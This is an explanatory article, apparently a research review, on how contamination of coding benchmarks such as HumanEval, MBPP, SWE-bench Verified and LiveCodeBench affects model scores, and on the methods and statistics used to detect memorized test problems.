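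New text was needed to remove the advantage, some of which remained when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead. Copies of test problems also had a stronger lasting effect when they were spread evenly through training than when they were bunched at the beginning or end. This is a problem for HumanEval, because its many copies on GitHub are likely to be scattered throughout a lab's training data.

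Score gains from training on test questions also faded in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Training on four copies of each question raised its scores on four benchmarks by an average of 17 points. Bordt and colleagues then continued training for 13% of the time remaining in the original run, and 87% of the increase disappeared. *Hubble* (2025) reports a similar dilution in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, based on comparisons after 100 billion and 500 billion training tokens.

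Nobody has run such an experiment on a frontier model, but Bordt and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate forgetting from a model's training settings. Most large models train with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the fraction of an update from step t₁ that is still present at step t₂ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

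Forgetting in their small model was faster than this product implies, so they treat the product as an upper limit on what remains. They conclude that Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The method doesn't support the same conclusion about the other 90%.

Forgetting may also be less complete than the scores suggest. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained two versions of four open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they included five copies of MBPP and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this training, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. They then put both versions through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into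 a useful assistant, on data that contained no test problems. Afterward, the contaminated versions scored higher again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

After fine-tuning on worked examples, the contaminated models did better only on the tests they had seen. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also did somewhat better on HumanEval, which the researchers had not added to the training data, so part of what they had learned from the test problems was useful elsewhere. But these gains are small relative to the noise. The 95% interval for a difference between two single scores on MBPP's 500 test problems is about six points either way, and the researchers trained only one pair of models for each setting. No single gap on MBPP is convincing, so the case that post-training recovers memories of the test problems rests on the pattern recurring across models and benchmarks.

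### Training problems that mean the same thing

Labs try to filter out exact copies of test problems, so the remaining contamination may consist mostly of problems with the same task in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the rest, and used a language model to judge whether each close match would teach a solution to the test problem. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP test problem. For the task of flattening a nested list, for example, the training data contained a different program that does the same job. Several published filtering methods applied together would have removed only 0.57% of the MBPP equivalents.

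To measure the effect, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on half of MBPP and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval.

| Extra training data | Half it trained on | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Equivalent problems | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

(The 46.4% is the single MBPP baseline that the paper uses for both halves.)

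Training on exact copies of test problems mostly taught the model particular answers. Training on equivalent problems raised its scores about as much on the half of MBPP left out of training (7 points) as on the half used for training, and more on HumanEval (12 points). Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could explain the 7-point rise but is a less likely explanation for the 12-point rise. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the worked answers for this training, so some of the gain may come from the quality of those answers.

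It isn't clear that training on synthetic exercises like these should count as contamination. Students also get better at short Python exercises by practising them, and programmers do need to flatten lists. But if two labs' synthetic data covers this type of exercise, both models could score highly on HumanEval and MBPP without having memorized a test problem, and their similar scores would be little evidence of how they compare on other kinds of code. Matton and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which improved scores on HumanEval but not on LBPP, is consistent with this.

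Even a small share of such data can affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP problem. They planted equivalents at that rate for each problem in half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did with clean training. Although the rate for each problem was low, the planted examples together made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

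### How much of this applies to frontier models?

The experiments that planted test problems in training data used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and those that trained models from scratch with varying doses of these problems used far smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying their thresholds directly to frontier models. Several differences between small and frontier models matter, and their effects are not all in the same direction.

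Larger models memorize more from the same exposure to test questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question added 5 points to the 124M model's score and 20 to the 1.6B model's. Frontier models are also trained on far more text, which dilutes the effect of each copy, but mainly for test problems that appear early in training. Labs add fine-tuning data, and usually synthetic exercises, near the end, when little new text follows.

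A capable model can also make better use of a fragment of a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could hardly do any mathematics, so they had to recite the whole solution. GPT-5.2 needed only a parameter name to pass the Django task. A frontier model may therefore benefit from fewer copies of a solution than are needed to memorize all of it.

Frontier models still retain SWE-bench material. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found signs of leaked information for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in every model it evaluated, and details of the patch or tests for more than 18%. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates that removing contaminated tasks lowers the ten best scores on that benchmark by up to 11.8% of their value.

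With recall at that level, exposure shared equally between models changes the gap very little. Suppose two models would solve 80% and 75% of SWE-bench Verified without help, and each recalls the answers to 18% of the tasks. They score 83.6% and 79.5%, so a 5-point gap becomes 4.1 points. If only the weaker model recalls them, it scores 79.5% against the stronger model's 80%, which would look like February's tie. (Remembering a detail of a patch doesn't guarantee a pass, so 18% may be too high for some models, and the figure is a minimum for others.)

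Contamination can explain a tie between a weaker and a stronger model only if the weaker one recalled considerably more of the test. Equal exposure would tend to favor the stronger model, since larger models memorize more from a few copies. The weaker model would need to have seen more copies of the problems, seen them later in training, or trained on synthetic data that resembled them more closely. Any of these is possible, but outsiders can't check because the labs don't publish their training data.

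Shared recall is a more plausible cause of similar scores on HumanEval. The problems have circulated since 2021, dozens of copies of each are on GitHub, and the solutions are short enough to memorize. If two models could solve 90% and 80% of the problems unaided, and each recalled the answers to 70% of the problems it couldn't solve, they would score 97% and 94%. That difference is about five problems, too few to rule out chance. But frontier models can probably solve most of HumanEval without recall. If so, their scores would be nearly as close on unseen problems of the same difficulty.

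## How can contamination be detected?

Memorized answers can hide a better model's lead, especially if the weaker model has memorized more of the test. To detect this, we need to measure how much each model recalls, and the available methods depend on access. A lab can search its own training data. Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability it gives to each token. Outsiders testing a closed model can usually see only the text it writes.

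| Access | Method | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching word sequences | Common code that anyone might write | Reworded or translated copies |
| Training data | Embeddings with a model judge | Similar problems that need different solutions | Copies outside the judge's shortlist |
| Token probabilities | Membership tests | Text that is easy to predict | Small edits to familiar code |
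| Text output | Asking for the solution | A good guess from the hints | Knowledge that the prompts don't bring out |
| Text output | Withholding the code | Familiarity with the project | Recall of details the test doesn't ask for |
| Text output | Comparing finished patches with the reference | Fixes that have one natural form | One recalled detail in otherwise original code |

### Searching the training data

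The simplest search cuts each test problem into overlapping runs of, say, ten tokens and flags the problem if enough of those runs appear in the training data. Short programs cause false alarms. A natural solution to HumanEval's `incr_list` is `return [x + 1 for x in l]`, which must appear in plenty of code by people who never saw the benchmark. Longer runs cause fewer false alarms but miss more altered copies. In a solution of 54 tokens, HumanEval's average, five evenly spaced changes are enough to break every ten-token run. Comparing program structure, as Riddell and colleagues did, can detect a copy with changed names but not one that solves the problem in a different way.

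Embeddings catch more rewordings. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The search then returns the training passages whose lists are closest to each test problem's. But a close passage may or may not give away the solution. Matton and colleagues' float and verb problems, for example, would probably lie close together. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the close matches in their search of Olmo 3's training data. Judging every possible pair would be far too expensive, so the model judges only a shortlist, and the search misses any copy outside it.

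Labs can run such searches on training data that nobody else sees. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes one for CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It picked questions with distinctive answers, looked for exact matches, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, even though it had filtered out the test's images. It withheld the model's score on another image-based test, MMMU-Pro, after finding a large fraction of that test's images in the data. Anthropic doesn't say how many of SWE-bench's reference patches remain in the training data.

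### Measuring how predictable a text is

Training on a passage makes it more predictable to the model. Membership tests use this to guess whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest one averages the log-probability of every token, while Min-K% averages only the least likely ones:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

E is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, so for a 50-token passage and K = 20 it has ten tokens. New text usually contains a few tokens that the model gives a low probability, such as an odd variable name, while a memorized passage contains almost none. A score close to zero therefore suggests that the model was trained on the passage.

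*BenchChecker*, which also proposes its own method, checked these tests on models whose training data is public. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified patches, Min-K% scored 0.51 for the open model StarCoder2. The test flagged 44% of the patches that were in the training data, but also 34% of those that weren't. Three other membership tests generally did no better.

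One reason is that many patches are tiny. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the reference patch only replaces the number 1 with the variable `right`. The surrounding code is equally familiar to a model before and after the fix, so contamination tests give both versions nearly the same score.

Min-K% did better at recognising whole repositories, with an AUC of 0.81. But all the clean repositories in that comparison dated from after the training data's cutoff, so the test may partly have detected newer code rather than unseen code. It also needs token probabilities, which the providers of closed frontier models don't supply in full. These tests are therefore of little use for checking the models at the top of the leaderboards.

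### Asking the model for the answer

OpenAI used GPT-5 to elicit memorized information about SWE-bench Verified tasks from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns with the model being tested. It could rewrite the prompts, change tactics and supply the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

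The example from Gemini 3 Flash is the most convincing. The task was to fix a Django rule for valid usernames that wrongly allowed a line break at the end. The model produced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change when given only the task's ID.

GPT-5.2's patch doesn't exactly match the reference patch, although OpenAI says it does. The task was to stop Django from querying its database when a login has no username. Given part of the description, GPT-5.2 produced the condition in the reference patch, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention, so it clearly had some information about the fix. But it put the condition too early, before the code that looks for the username under another field name. Submitted unchanged, its version would introduce a new bug by rejecting a login that passes an email address in place of a username.

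Opus 4.5's example doesn't show knowledge of the fix. The model quoted a comment and a condition from Astropy word for word, but the reference patch deletes those lines. A model could have learned them from any copy of Astropy from before the fix, and the code it receives for the task also contains them.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks reached each rating. It also gives no results for tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would show how often a model guesses correctly when a questioner who knows the answer keeps pressing it. The probe can also miss contamination, because a model may fail to describe a patch on request but still remember it when it sees the relevant code. The probe therefore shows that frontier models remember some SWE-bench material, but it can't rank them by how much they remember. On SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure never recovered a complete reference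 patch.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* had people question the model and judge its answers. They split each issue report into pieces ordered from general to specific and revealed them one at a time. The model began with the task's ID and a few pieces, without the code, the patch or the tests. After each round, the judges looked for correct details that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt. They sorted these into affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, and lines of the patch or tests.

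The paper found signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, but this includes tasks where the model recovered only a file or function name. A model trained on a lot of Django code could often do that for a bug that wasn't in its training data. The model recovered patch or test details in more than 18% of tasks, which is better evidence that the solution was in its training data, though a short fix can also be easy to guess.

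### Withholding the code

Another approach is to remove information the model should need and check whether it still succeeds. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models an issue report and the repository's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference patch. OpenAI's o3 had the best result on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%. On issues from repositories outside SWE-bench, no model got more than 53%.

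That gap is about six standard errors, with 500 tasks in one group and 245 in the other, so chance can't explain it. Some issue reports contain file paths, so Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy without those reports. The outside tasks came from seven popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are very likely in the training data too. The 53% is therefore a rough measure of what a model can do with good guesses and ordinary familiarity with a project, and the other 23 points need a further explanation.

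Models may have memorized the benchmark tasks, but they may instead be unusually familiar with SWE-bench's repositories, or those projects may have more predictable file names. To separate memory of a task from familiarity with its project, Liang and colleagues also collected 217 mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories. A model that has memorized particular tasks should do worse on these issues than on the benchmark tasks, while one that is only familiar with the projects should do about as well on both. A model that has learned where Django's login code is can use that on old and new Django bugs, but not on a company's private code.

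In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the reference patch modifies and asked models to recreate them from the issue report and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token runs in the output that matched the real code. Up to 35% matched on SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 18% on two other benchmarks. One of these consists of C# tasks and the other of code reorganisation tasks with very short instructions, so differences in language and type of work may explain part of the gap.

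Anthropic used the same principle on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Without web access or extended reasoning, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions. Some answers followed long deductions, and counting only short replies reduced the figure to 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization. No similar bound exists for SWE-bench scores. Identifying the right file without seeing the code is only one step towards a fix, and in the real benchmark a model can search the repository for that file.

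### BenchChecker: was the fix still in the code?

*BenchChecker* looks for contamination without asking models for the solution. It first tests whether a model was trained on a repository, then checks whether the reference patch was still in that repository's code when the model's training data ended.

The repository test looks for words that recur within a project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. It shows the model the code leading up to such a word, samples many continuations, and counts a hit if any of them contains the word. A model that never saw the project will still get some hits by luck. If it does so with probability P₀ per prompt, the chance of at least k hits in n prompts is

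$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For Python, a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best. With 50 prompts, chance alone would then produce four hits on average, and ten or more only 0.6% of the time, so ten hits would be good evidence that the model trained on the repository. Eight hits would barely pass the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.044).

The result depends heavily on P₀. For Java, which is more repetitive, the best value was about 0.2. At that value, an unseen repository would average ten hits in 50 prompts, so ten hits gives a p of 0.56. The formula also treats the prompts as independent, but prompts from one project often share code, which can make p too small. The researchers remove near-duplicates to limit this, and they give more weight to hits on rare, unpredictable words.

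The patch test compares the reference patch with the corresponding code in the last version of the repository before the model's training cutoff, without querying the model. If every line of the patch has a close enough counterpart, the task counts as contaminated. If the comparison is inconclusive, the program inserts the corresponding pre-cutoff code into the buggy version and runs the benchmark's tests. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, the two steps together caught 97.9% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the clean ones, with an AUC of 0.945. Across six benchmarks, the AUC was around 0.9.

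That is good accuracy for detecting whether a patch was in the training data, which is the method's purpose. The repository test found that every closed model tested had trained on all 12 SWE-bench Verified repositories. Only the patch test therefore distinguishes between tasks, and it gives the same result for any two models with the same cutoff date. For most of the ten best systems on the leaderboard, removing the tasks it flagged left 174 of the 500.

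| Estimated time for a person | Tasks left | Relative change in solve rate, top ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 min | 57 of 194 | from +0.7% to −13.6% |
| 15 min to 1 h | 91 of 261 | from +2.1% to −3.4% |
| 1 to 4 h | 25 of 42 | from −20.0% to −28.6% |

(Two systems that use GPT-5 have a different cutoff, which left 149 tasks.)

The researchers conclude that models rely more on memory for harder bugs, but the sample is too small to establish this. The best system, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, solved ten of the 17 contaminated tasks in the longest of these categories and nine of the 25 others, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. All ten systems showed a similar drop, but they attempted the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models, so their agreement adds little evidence.

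### Do the removed tasks differ in other ways?

The remaining tasks are harder as a group. BenchChecker kept 29% of the tasks that take under 15 minutes but 60% of those that take one to four hours. The patch test contributes to this because it normally requires every line of the fix to have survived, and a longer fix has more lines that can change. If each line had an independent 97% chance of surviving, a 5-line fix would survive intact 86% of the time and a 50-line fix 22% of the time.

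We can estimate how much of the overall drop comes from the harder mix of tasks by applying each system's solve rate in each time category to the tasks that remain. For the Doubao-Seed system, the harder mix alone would lower the score from 78.8% to 76.3%. The actual score was 74.7%, so the mix accounts for about 60% of the drop. Across the top ten systems, this share ranges from 37% to 61%.

The rest may not be recall either. The surviving tasks involve code that developers later removed or rewrote, and such code may be more intricate than its estimated repair time suggests. Some of the "clean" fixes may also have been in the training data, which would cause an error in the other direction. A lab could have trained on older copies, full project histories or discussions of the fix, none of which the patch test covers.

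The effect seems to have weakened over time. Filtering lowered GPT-4's best score from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative drop of 42.5%, while the relative drop for Doubao-Seed's best score was 5.2%. The paper describes this as a decline from about 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025 and attributes it to better generalisation. But 5% is the lowest figure for any 2025 model in the comparison, and the others range from 8.7% to 14.7%. Measuring the drop relative to the score also makes it look larger for weak models. In log-odds, the drop is 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.23 for Doubao-Seed, so Doubao-Seed's drop is about a third of GPT-4's, compared with about an eighth when measured relative to the score.

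Filtering left the order of the top ten unchanged, apart from ties, so contamination of this kind didn't create the ranking. The gap between first and tenth widened from 8.4 points to 12.6, perhaps because shared recall had been compressing the scores. The cause could equally be the harder mix of tasks or noise, since a score on 174 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### Comparing finished patches

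Investigators can also check whether models' patches reproduce the reference patches. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale, compared the two for successful solutions to tasks that reorganise existing code. Overlap was the number of added lines the two patches shared, divided by the number of distinct lines across both. It averaged 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. If the models had been reproducing the reference patches from memory, many values would have been close to 1. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember the plan of a solution and write its own lines.

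Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, also compared a model's patches with each other, on the assumption that a model should write the same patch every time if it has memorized the solution, but different ones if it works the problem out. Opus 4.6 solved nine SWE-bench Verified problems five times each, in separate sessions. For each of the two Django problems from OpenAI's published examples, it wrote five identical patches that closely matched the reference, without any visible analysis.

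Easy problems could produce the same result. Both Django fixes are very short, whereas Song chose comparison problems that most systems fail. The issue report can also contain the answer. The username report, as Gemini reproduced it in OpenAI's probe, includes the corrected pattern, so Opus 4.6 could have copied it from the prompt. Song reports a perfect separation between recall and reasoning, but got it after using the results to reclassify two of the nine problems.

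### Anthropic's screen and the objection to it

Anthropic also screened for copied patches, on a larger scale, in its comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. A Claude model estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that each patch was memorized. Signs of memorization included identical code where other approaches were possible and comments with the same distinctive wording. The model was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged long stretches of identical comments.

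If any attempt at a problem by any model in the comparison exceeded the screen's threshold, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models and recalculated their pass rates. It repeated this at every threshold. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout, though the results became unstable once fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

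kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, a short simulation posted on GitHub, challenges that inference. It creates 500 problems, of which a simulated Opus solves 80%. A simulated Mythos gets the same results, except that it also "solves" half of Opus's failures purely by memorization. These extra solutions get higher memorization scores than they would otherwise have had, but many remain in the middle of the range. When the code recalculates the pass rates at each threshold, Mythos keeps nearly all of its lead. A lead that consists entirely of recall could therefore pass a screen of this kind.

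However, the simulation filters each model by its own scores, so the two models end up with different sets of problems, whereas Anthropic removed a problem for every model if any model triggered the threshold. The expected results of the simulation can be calculated under both rules.

| Threshold | Problems left for Mythos | Lead with separate filters (points) | Lead with Anthropic's shared filter (points) |
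|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 72% | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With the shared filter, more than half of the artificial lead disappears at a threshold of 0.7, and nearly all of it at 0.3. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, Mythos Preview's lead, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, narrowed by at most 3.5 points at 0.7. The objection as published therefore fails, because the screen would have exposed the kind of memorization that kmdupr33 simulated.

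A stronger version of the objection is that the auditor may be bad at detecting recall. If its scores were unrelated to memorization, the filter would remove problems at random and any lead would remain at every threshold. Mythos Preview's lead on SWE-bench Verified is about 66 problems. The 0.7 threshold removed at most 15% of the benchmark, leaving at least 425 problems, and the lead on those was at least 9.6 points, or about 41 problems. If the whole lead came from recall, the auditor must have missed at least 62% of the recalled solutions.

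A miss rate that high is possible because a single recalled name, such as GPT-5.2's `edit_only`, is hard for an auditor to notice in otherwise original code. Anthropic is concerned about memorized harder problems because Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly stable as flagged problems returned to the set, while the older models' rates fell. The simulated models show the same pattern under the shared filter.

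Anthropic could measure the auditor's false alarm rate on problems published after a model's training, where every flag would be wrong. It could measure the miss rate by deliberately training a model on the answers and counting the copied patches that the auditor doesn't flag. The system card reports neither rate, but it does report that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data, which is better evidence. Together with the screen, this makes it unlikely that recall accounts for the whole lead, though recall could account for several points.

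### Exposure doesn't prove that a score depended on recall

Recall raises a score only if the model was trained on the solution, can recall enough of it during the test, and could not solve the problem otherwise. Most of these methods test only whether the model was trained on benchmark material or can recall it.

BenchChecker's results show that exposure and success are only loosely connected. All ten top systems failed 30 tasks whose fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the systems usually looked for the bug in the wrong place, so a remembered fix would not have helped. All ten also solved 61 tasks whose fixes had apparently disappeared from the code before the cutoff. The issue reports for 21 of those tasks suggested the solution, so a model could produce something close to the reference patch without remembering it.

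The Astropy task from OpenAI's probe is similar. Opus 4.5 could reproduce from memory the code that the fix deletes, but when Song gave the task to Opus 4.6, its five patches differed from each other and mostly didn't resemble the reference. Opus 4.6 may not have memorized that code, or it may have memorized it and still worked out the fix itself. A detector would also be right to flag the patch that Mythos Preview seemed to recall after testing its own solution, but the model would probably have passed without it.

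Anthropic's CharXiv results more clearly distinguish having seen a test's answers from relying on them. Most of the test's questions and answers were in the training data, but Mythos Preview scored higher on 100 rewritten questions with different answers than on the originals, as did two competing models. If the models had relied heavily on memorized answers, their scores should have fallen. New and altered coding problems allow the same kind of check. They can also show whether one model's score drops more than another's, which none of the detection methods has established for two closely ranked frontier models.

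## Do models separate on new or altered problems?

New coding tests usually spread models out more than old ones do. But new problems are usually harder as well, and difficulty alone can widen the gaps, so the wider spread doesn't prove that memorized answers had kept scores on the old tests close.

### LBPP was new, but it was also harder

In 2024, Matton and colleagues tested 28 models on HumanEval and on LBPP, their set of new Python problems. The seven models that scored between 82% and 92% on HumanEval scored between 40% and 64% on LBPP.

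| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 54% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 53% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 49% | 1.6 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 40% | 1.9 |

The range grew from 10 points to 24, but in log-odds it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.98. Extra difficulty could therefore explain the wider range even if no model recalled solutions.

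Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain why the order changed. In the Rasch model, harder problems lower every model's log-odds of success equally, so the ranking should stay the same. Mistral Large came first on HumanEval but fifth on LBPP. The other six models' log-odds fell by an average of 1.6, and a fall of that size would have left Mistral Large at 70% on LBPP instead of 50%. It may have memorized more of HumanEval than its rivals had, or its developers may have picked the version that scored best on HumanEval. It may also be worse at the kinds of problem in LBPP, or the difference may be due to chance. Its fall exceeds the average of the others by about 2.5 standard errors, but the most extreme of seven models would deviate that much by chance nearly one time in ten.

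The two tests ranked all 28 models in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.95). Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, dropping from eighth to fourteenth.

LBPP is also biased against Cohere's models, because Cohere told the annotators to write problems that one of its own strong models couldn't solve. Cohere's Command R+ and Anthropic's Claude 2 both scored 65% on HumanEval, but on LBPP Command R+ scored 22% and Claude 2 scored 34%. This filter alone could have caused the gap, so the gap may not show that the two models differ on unseen problems in general. None of the seven leading models comes from Cohere, so the filter probably had less effect on their order.

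Difficulty has a similar effect on recent tests. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks in Snorkel's Senior SWE-Bench, a 40% relative improvement over Opus 4.8. This implies that Opus 4.8 passed about 44%. The gap between the two models is therefore about 18 points, compared with 8 points on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's results. In log-odds, however, the gap on the newer test is about half as large as on SWE-bench Verified (0.7 against 1.4).

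### Matching old problems with new ones

To separate recall from difficulty, an evaluator needs to test the same models on old and new problems that are equally hard. For models A and B, the quantity of interest is how much more A loses than B on the new problems:

$$D = (s_{A,\text{old}} - s_{A,\text{new}}) - (s_{B,\text{old}} - s_{B,\text{new}})$$

If both models score 80% on the old problems, but A scores 70% on the new ones and B scores 78%, then D is 8 points and the old tie hid B's lead. If D is close to zero, the old gap was a fair guide to the new one, even if both models' scores changed.

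Evaluators can match old and new problems for difficulty using measures that don't depend on the models being compared, such as a contest's difficulty labels or the time a repair would take a person. These measures are rough, so evaluators can also test a control model whose training data ends before both sets were published, or after both. If the control also scores lower on the new problems, they are probably harder, and evaluators can subtract its drop from the other models' drops.

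Subtracting percentage points can still mislead if the models differ a lot in ability. If the new problems are half a log-odds unit harder, a model at 50% falls by 12.2 points and a model at 80% falls by 9.2, so D would be 3 points even if neither model recalled any problems. Comparing problems within narrow bands of difficulty, or working in log-odds, reduces this error.

The design also requires many problems, because the old and new sets both add noise. For two models scoring near 80% with one attempt per problem, detecting a D of 5 points takes about 1,000 old problems and 1,000 new ones, and sets of new problems are rarely that large.

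### Do scores fall after the training cutoff?

LiveCodeBench collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that the scores of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model was released. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems published from November 2023 onward, when OpenAI says its training data ended. Both falls occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from the other sites changed more smoothly.

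Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can wrongly suggest contamination. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, because models know more about events close to their cutoff and this advantage fades with time. In coding contests, later problems tend to be harder, which can also lower scores without contamination.

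Zhang and Stadie therefore looked for a sudden fall in scores at the cutoff. They compared each model's scores on LiveCodeBench problems published in the 160 days before its cutoff and the 160 days after. For GPT-4o, this meant about 207 old problems and 194 new ones. They then subtracted the score change of control models with later cutoffs, for which that date should make no difference. The remainder estimates how much the model gained from having seen problems published shortly before its cutoff.

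| Model | Cutoff | Extra fall at the cutoff (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 8.9 | 1.5 to 16.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 7.9 | −0.2 to 15.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

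(The GPT-4o and Claude figures compare problems within the same difficulty category. Without that adjustment, they are 9.0 and 9.5.)

The result for GPT-4o is the most convincing. It barely changed with the width of the window, and no date more than a month from the cutoff gave a larger fall. However, one of its two controls, DeepSeek-R1, may be unsuitable. Zhang and Stadie treat its cutoff as later than every problem in the set, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists it as October 2023, the same month as GPT-4o's. Using only the other control, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still gives an estimated fall of 9.4 points.

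The four newer models showed no clear sign of recall, but their intervals extend about seven points either way, so a gain of several points could have gone unnoticed. DeepSeek-V3's largest falls occurred in April and May 2024, before its cutoff in July. By the paper's formula, GPT-5's negative result means that the controls' scores fell more than GPT-5's did, although the text describes the opposite. GPT-5 may have handled the harder problems better than the controls did, but GPT-5 and the controls responded too differently for the method to measure GPT-5's recall.

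These estimates apply only to problems published near each cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie tried to extend GPT-4o's result to all of LiveCodeBench, the correction ranged from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 17, depending on their assumptions.

Even so, a nine-point advantage could easily create or hide a lead. A contest problem from January 2024 was published after GPT-4o's training cutoff but before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so a comparison on problems from that month would tend to favor Claude. A fair comparison has to use only problems published after both cutoffs.

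LiveCodeBench's v6 release has no problems dated after the cutoffs of many current models. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that v6 contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Zhang and Stadie list cutoffs of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so every v6 problem is old for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025, so only about three months of problems are new for it. Close v6 scores for these models are therefore ties on mostly old problems, even though LiveCodeBench began as a test of new ones.

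### Rewording short problems

Researchers can alter old problems instead of waiting for new ones, which keeps the difficulty roughly the same. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the descriptions of 400 LiveCodeBench problems, published between May 2023 and March 2024, so that the original solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems published after their training cutoffs, but neither showed a clear drop with the rewritten descriptions.

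The fall in scores from older to newer problems disappeared after rewording, which suggests that the models had been recognising the original text. The rewording didn't change the required programs, so the fall should have remained if the older problems had simply been easier. But the rewording could also have made some descriptions clearer or introduced mistakes, and those effects might differ between old and new problems.

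An experiment with scientific papers instead of code also supports the recognition explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They made a fill-in-the-blank question from the text of each paper and had a language model write another question about the same paper. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced OLMo 2's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of those the language model wrote.

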